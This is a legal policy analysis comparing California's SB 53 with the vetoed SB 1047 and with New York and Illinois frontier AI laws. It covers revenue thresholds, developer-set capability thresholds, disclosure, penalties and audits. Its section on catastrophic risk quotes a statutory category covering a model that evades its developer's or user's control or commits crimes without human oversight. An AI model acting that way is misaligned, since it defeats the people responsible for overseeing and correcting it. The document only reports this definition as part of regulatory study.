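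SB 53 divides developers of frontier models by revenue and has no condition about the cost of training. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The July version of the bill had no revenue condition. The Assembly committee then proposed one of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested. The committee presented this as a response to the working group's doubts about compute, though the group had also warned against thresholds based on the developer. Later amendments raised the figure to $500 million.

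Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only large developers have to publish anything about dangerous capabilities.

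Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

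The companies from the earlier examples show how differently the two approaches sort developers. The revenues are invented.

| Company | SB 1047, 5 June 2024 text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather company with a $120 million model | Could claim an exemption before training | Not covered |
| Developer A, with revenue of $2 billion, whose tests show its model is harmless | Exempt from most duties after testing | Owes the heavier duties anyway |
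| Developer B, with revenue of $300 million, which expects its model to be weaker than A's | Could claim an exemption before training | Owes only the lighter duties, even if its model turns out stronger than A's |

The result for B is similar to an exemption, but B doesn't have to compare its model with anyone else's. If B's revenue rises to $900 million in 2027, the heavier duties begin in 2028, even if its model hasn't changed. The revenue threshold gives A no relief.

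SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. B, as a smaller developer, must still report a critical safety incident, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under the penalty section for failing to do so. Other laws might still apply.

The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups objected to this division, arguing in a letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the working group's warning and its DeepSeek example. The letter is quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second staff analysis dated 11 September. Their objection is sound if the aim is to find dangerous models. But revenue is a better measure than SB 1047's $100 million training cost for sparing companies that can't easily afford compliance, because a start-up could reach that cost by spending most of the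 money it had raised.

The Legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then have to pass another law.

### Disclosure instead of a ban on release

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A large developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but the law leaves the decision to the developer. A release can still be unlawful if the developer's own published framework prohibits it, because the developer must comply with that framework.

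SB 53 also drops the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. In July the committee proposed that they at least disclose whether they could, but the final law does not mention this.

These choices greatly reduce the burden on a developer whose harmless model is included by mistake. SB 1047 would have required the developer to build and maintain protections that the model might not need. SB 53 requires the developer to assess the model, publish a summary and follow its own framework, which can require very little for a model that does badly on dangerous tasks.

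Cheaper duties do not by themselves make an exemption pointless, because they may also prevent less harm. Take the invented figures used earlier to weigh the exemption, but suppose that the duties cost $500,000 per model instead of $5 million. The exemption then saves an average of $360,000 per covered model, and still wrongly releases 30 percent of the hazardous tenth. With a possible harm of $500 million, that is a bad trade if the duties lower the chance of catastrophe from a hazardous model by more than 2.4 percentage points:

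$360,000 / (0.1 × 0.3 × $500 million) = 0.024.

Nobody knows whether disclosure lowers the risk by that much. But an exemption could now save so little that legislators might reasonably decide it isn't worth drafting and policing. It would also remove the published test results that outsiders could use to check whether a developer deserved the exemption.

### Capability thresholds that developers set themselves

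A large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The committee added this requirement in its July amendments. In its analysis that month, the committee noted that Google and OpenAI already reported how close their models were to such thresholds, and argued that outside experts could check a developer's account by testing the model against the same thresholds.

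A framework can serve part of the exemption's purpose. Suppose it requires extra safeguards only for models that can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer tests a new model, finds that it falls well short of that threshold, publishes a summary and releases the model without those safeguards. As under the exemption, a finding about capability has reduced what the developer has to do. However, the law still covers the model, and the developer has to repeat the process for the next one.

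SB 53 also lets the developer set its own limit and, unlike SB 1047, does not require it to allow for later modifications or include a safety margin. In the earlier example, those two allowances raised a model's score from 60 to 85, above the limit of 80. Under SB 53, a developer whose framework considered only the finished model could report that the model scored 60, below the limit.

SB 53 also does not specify how confident a developer must be in ruling out dangerous capabilities. The companies that could not rule them out in 2025 applied stronger safeguards because their own policies required it. SB 53 would hold a large developer to such a policy once the developer had published it, but does not require the developer to adopt one.

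SB 53 also lets a developer change its thresholds, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that got a disappointing test result could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later, so the rule is weaker than a pass mark fixed before training. However, SB 53 makes the framework and its changes public, apart from permitted redactions, while the evidence for an exemption under SB 1047 would have gone only to a state office.

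The committee's July amendments would also have required a developer to report to the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of its dangerous-capability thresholds. The final law dropped this requirement, so crossing a threshold is not in itself a reportable incident.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The thresholds have to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

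- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's second category covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This is narrower than the exemption's test, which also counted help given to a human hacker. The July version of SB 53 had also covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack".

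The new definition avoids the circularity of the old one because "expert-level" help is a fixed standard, at least in principle, and does not depend on which other models are exempt. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

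### A clause that let developers exclude harmless models

An earlier version of SB 53, dated 8 July 2025, came closer to reviving the exemption. It would have required "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how, if at all, they excluded models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks".

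This clause let developers classify their own models. It did not specify a confidence level, safety margin or testing method, or require a certificate. A developer only had to disclose what it was doing, although a materially false statement about catastrophic risk would have violated another part of the bill.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected even to this, complaining that the bill "inappropriately places the burden on developers to justify" leaving large models out of their protocols. In the same letter, they asked for a law more focused on models with dangerous capabilities and suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for measuring those capabilities. Chamber of Progress likewise wanted a threshold based on capabilities, deployment and uses. It also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the July text did not contain.

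The trade groups wanted the law to apply according to a model's capabilities, but the Chamber did not want developers to have to show what those capabilities were. Agreed benchmarks could settle clear cases, but someone would still bear the burden of proof in doubtful ones.

The final law has no exclusion clause, and a large developer's framework must apply to all of its frontier models. The committee's September analysis lists many ways in which the bill had been narrowed but does not mention this change. The clause was probably dropped because it had lost most of its purpose. Under the July version, a company that had trained one enormous model also had to address its small foundation models, and needed a way to exclude them. The September amendments limited the bill to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excluded the small ones automatically.

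### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

The Chamber had asked for a rule limited to intentional or, at most, reckless falsehoods. The Legislature chose a middle course. Unlike perjury law, SB 53 can penalize a developer for an honest but unreasonable statement, but the punishment is far milder. It is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it.

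Suppose Developer A reports in March that its model did not reach its threshold for biological weapons, and outside researchers prove in June that it did. The outcome depends on what A knew and how carefully it tested. The SB 1047 column assumes that A had claimed an exemption after testing a model that used $150 million of compute.

| What A did | SB 1047, 5 June 2024 text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
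| Used good tests and missed a problem that nobody had identified | No perjury, and the exemption is probably not unreasonable | No violation |
| Honestly relied on a test that a rival had already shown to be too weak | No perjury, but A owed the duties it had skipped and faced up to $15 million for a first violation | Possible penalty of up to $1 million |
| Knew about the capability and hid it | Perjury, with up to four years in prison, as well as civil penalties | Penalty of up to $1 million |

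In the second case, a court would have to decide whether A's reliance on the test was reasonable. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no rule on rivals' unpublished discoveries, so A would have a good defence if it could not have learned about the problem.

The law does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exception, which here would be the developer. The Attorney General would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading.

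SB 53's rule against misleading statements covers more than the perjury certificate did, because it also applies outside the documents that the law requires. A misleading blog post or press release about catastrophic risk could break it.

In the discussion of the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant worried that developers might respond to the law's penalty by saying less about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the penalty would do more good than harm as long as the law also forced developers to give enough detail, which SB 53 probably did. That answer is more convincing for large developers, who must publish summaries of their risk assessments, than for smaller ones, who can avoid the subject.

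The old exemption set a 30-day deadline for reporting good-faith errors, but SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a report that was reasonable when published and later proves wrong. If the developer repeats the claim after learning the truth, the new statement would no longer be in good faith. It is less clear what happens if the developer leaves the old report on its website.

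The penalty may also be too small to matter to a large company. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it. If a false statement saved a developer $5 million in safety work, the developer would still keep $4 million after paying the maximum penalty for a single violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws might deter it more.

### Yearly review of the definitions

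By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the Legislature can change them. The July version would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Chamber of Commerce opposed that power as "unfettered or unchecked authority".

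The Department must consider how early and how easily people can tell whether a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria follow the working group's report. A test of capabilities meets them poorly, so it would be hard for the Department to recommend anything like the old exemption. According to the September analysis, however, the Department may still recommend definitions based on capabilities.

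The review is also meant to keep the law aimed at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a different target from dangerous models. If leading models start using 10^28 operations, the Department might recommend a higher threshold that would exclude models trained with 10^26, even if they could still help someone build a weapon. Like the power that SB 1047 would have given the Frontier Model Division, the review applies to whole classes of models and can't be used to exempt a single harmless one.

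### What people said they had learned from SB 1047

Neither committee analysis mentions the limited duty exemption. Both summarise SB 1047 as it stood at the end, after the exemption had gone, and the letters they quote discuss other parts of the bill. Any lesson that California drew from the exemption itself is therefore an inference. The lessons that people did state were more general:

- **Committee staff** contrasted SB 53's "light-touch approach" with its predecessor. They pointed out that it required no shutdown capability and created no new state board.
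- **Anthropic** said it supported SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".
- **The Secure AI Project**, one of the sponsors, emphasised that the bill did not dictate technical standards and asked for little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily.
- **The Chamber of Commerce** repeated its view from 2024 that a model's size is a poor measure of risk, and warned against bringing back a threshold based on the cost of compute.

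In his statement for the July hearing, Wiener relied on the working group's report. He mentioned the veto of SB 1047 but did not explain what he would have done differently.

A year after the exemption was dropped, the July text of Wiener's new bill still had an exclusion clause that let developers judge whether their models were harmless, which suggests that legislators had not given up on letting developers show this. But the judgement carried less legal weight. It no longer required a sworn certificate or released a developer from a list of mandatory safeguards, so a mistake mattered less.

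### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent a total of more than $100 million on training compute. It prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

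This kind of ban doesn't need a separate exemption for harmless models, because releasing one doesn't violate the ban. But the developer has to judge the risk correctly before release and may have to defend that judgement in court. SB 1047 worked the same way after June 2024.

The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with a version of California's SB 53. Legislators resisted some of her changes but eventually agreed to use SB 53 as the base and keep a few stricter provisions, not including the ban. Hochul signed the original bill, including the ban, on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it the following year. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

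The amended act uses the same thresholds as SB 53, which are more than 10^26 operations for a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. It also covers only foundation models, so it wouldn't apply to the same weather model. A large developer can't avoid the act's requirements by showing that its general-purpose model is harmless. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, as well as the state's Empire AI research consortium, but that exemption depends on who develops the model, not on what it can do.

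Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's rules on the framework's content are somewhat stricter than California's, because they require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle various risks, while California's require only a description of how they "approach" them. New York's wording could make it harder to obscure a weak capability threshold with general language, though the developer still chooses the threshold.

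New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and oversee compliance. The Attorney General can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Illinois's SB 315

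Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law closely follows the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists its most notable additions as compulsory independent audits, stronger whistleblower procedures and a bar on local AI regulation, but does not include an exemption for harmless models among them.

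In Illinois, too, the heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins, like California's, with death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A large developer must publish a framework, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the developer must also provide summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the transparency reports and audits do not begin until 2028.

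Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers. California's committee had wanted a similar requirement starting in 2030, but the Legislature dropped it from SB 53. The committee thought companies should not assess themselves without independent oversight, much as the Future of Life Institute had argued about SB 1047 in 2024.

A compliance audit does not establish that a model is harmless. An auditor may find full compliance if the developer sets a high threshold for dangerous capabilities and follows its framework, even though a more cautious developer would have treated the same model as hazardous. The auditor is most useful when a company's published claims differ from its internal records, for example if it reported that a model had failed a test the company never ran.

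Anyone who violates the Illinois act by making a false statement faces a civil case. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act and that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. Illinois therefore has the outside check that SB 1047's exemption lacked, but a developer that passes the audit still has all its duties the following year.

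The three laws now differ mainly in enforcement:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Removed before taking effect | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
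| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

### An Illinois bill that revived the comparison

The closest thing to a revived exemption is in a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms. It defines these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

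A developer would get this protection if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety and security protocol, and had published a transparency report on the model. It could skip the protocol and the report if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

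This lets a developer rely on a comparison with an existing model, as SB 1047 did for exemptions before training. It improves on the earlier version by requiring the developer itself to have evaluated the reference model, so a company could not rely on a rival's secret test results or on a model that had qualified only by comparison with another.

The bill's test is whether two models are similar, not whether either is harmless. Suppose a developer evaluates its first model and finds that it can give serious help with a biological weapon. If the second model has the same ability, the developer may foresee no material difference and can skip the protocol and report for that model, though a developer that behaved recklessly would lose this protection. Read literally, the bill gives a worse claim to a developer whose second model is much weaker and harmless, because the difference between the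 models is material. Under SB 1047, the developer with the harmless model would have had the better claim to an exemption.

The bill does not mention a margin for safety or modifications by other people. A developer relying on the comparison would not have to file a certificate or tell the state that it was doing so. Only developers that seek protection through an agreement giving a federal agency access to their models for evaluation would have to file a certificate, which could not contain false statements or material omissions.

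Perhaps nobody would examine the comparison until the developer raised it as a defence after a disaster. The developer would then presumably have to prove that its expectation had been reasonable. If it failed, and had not published a protocol and report or qualified in another way, it would lose the bill's protection and face whatever liability ordinary law imposed. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to file their reasons with the state within weeks of releasing the model.
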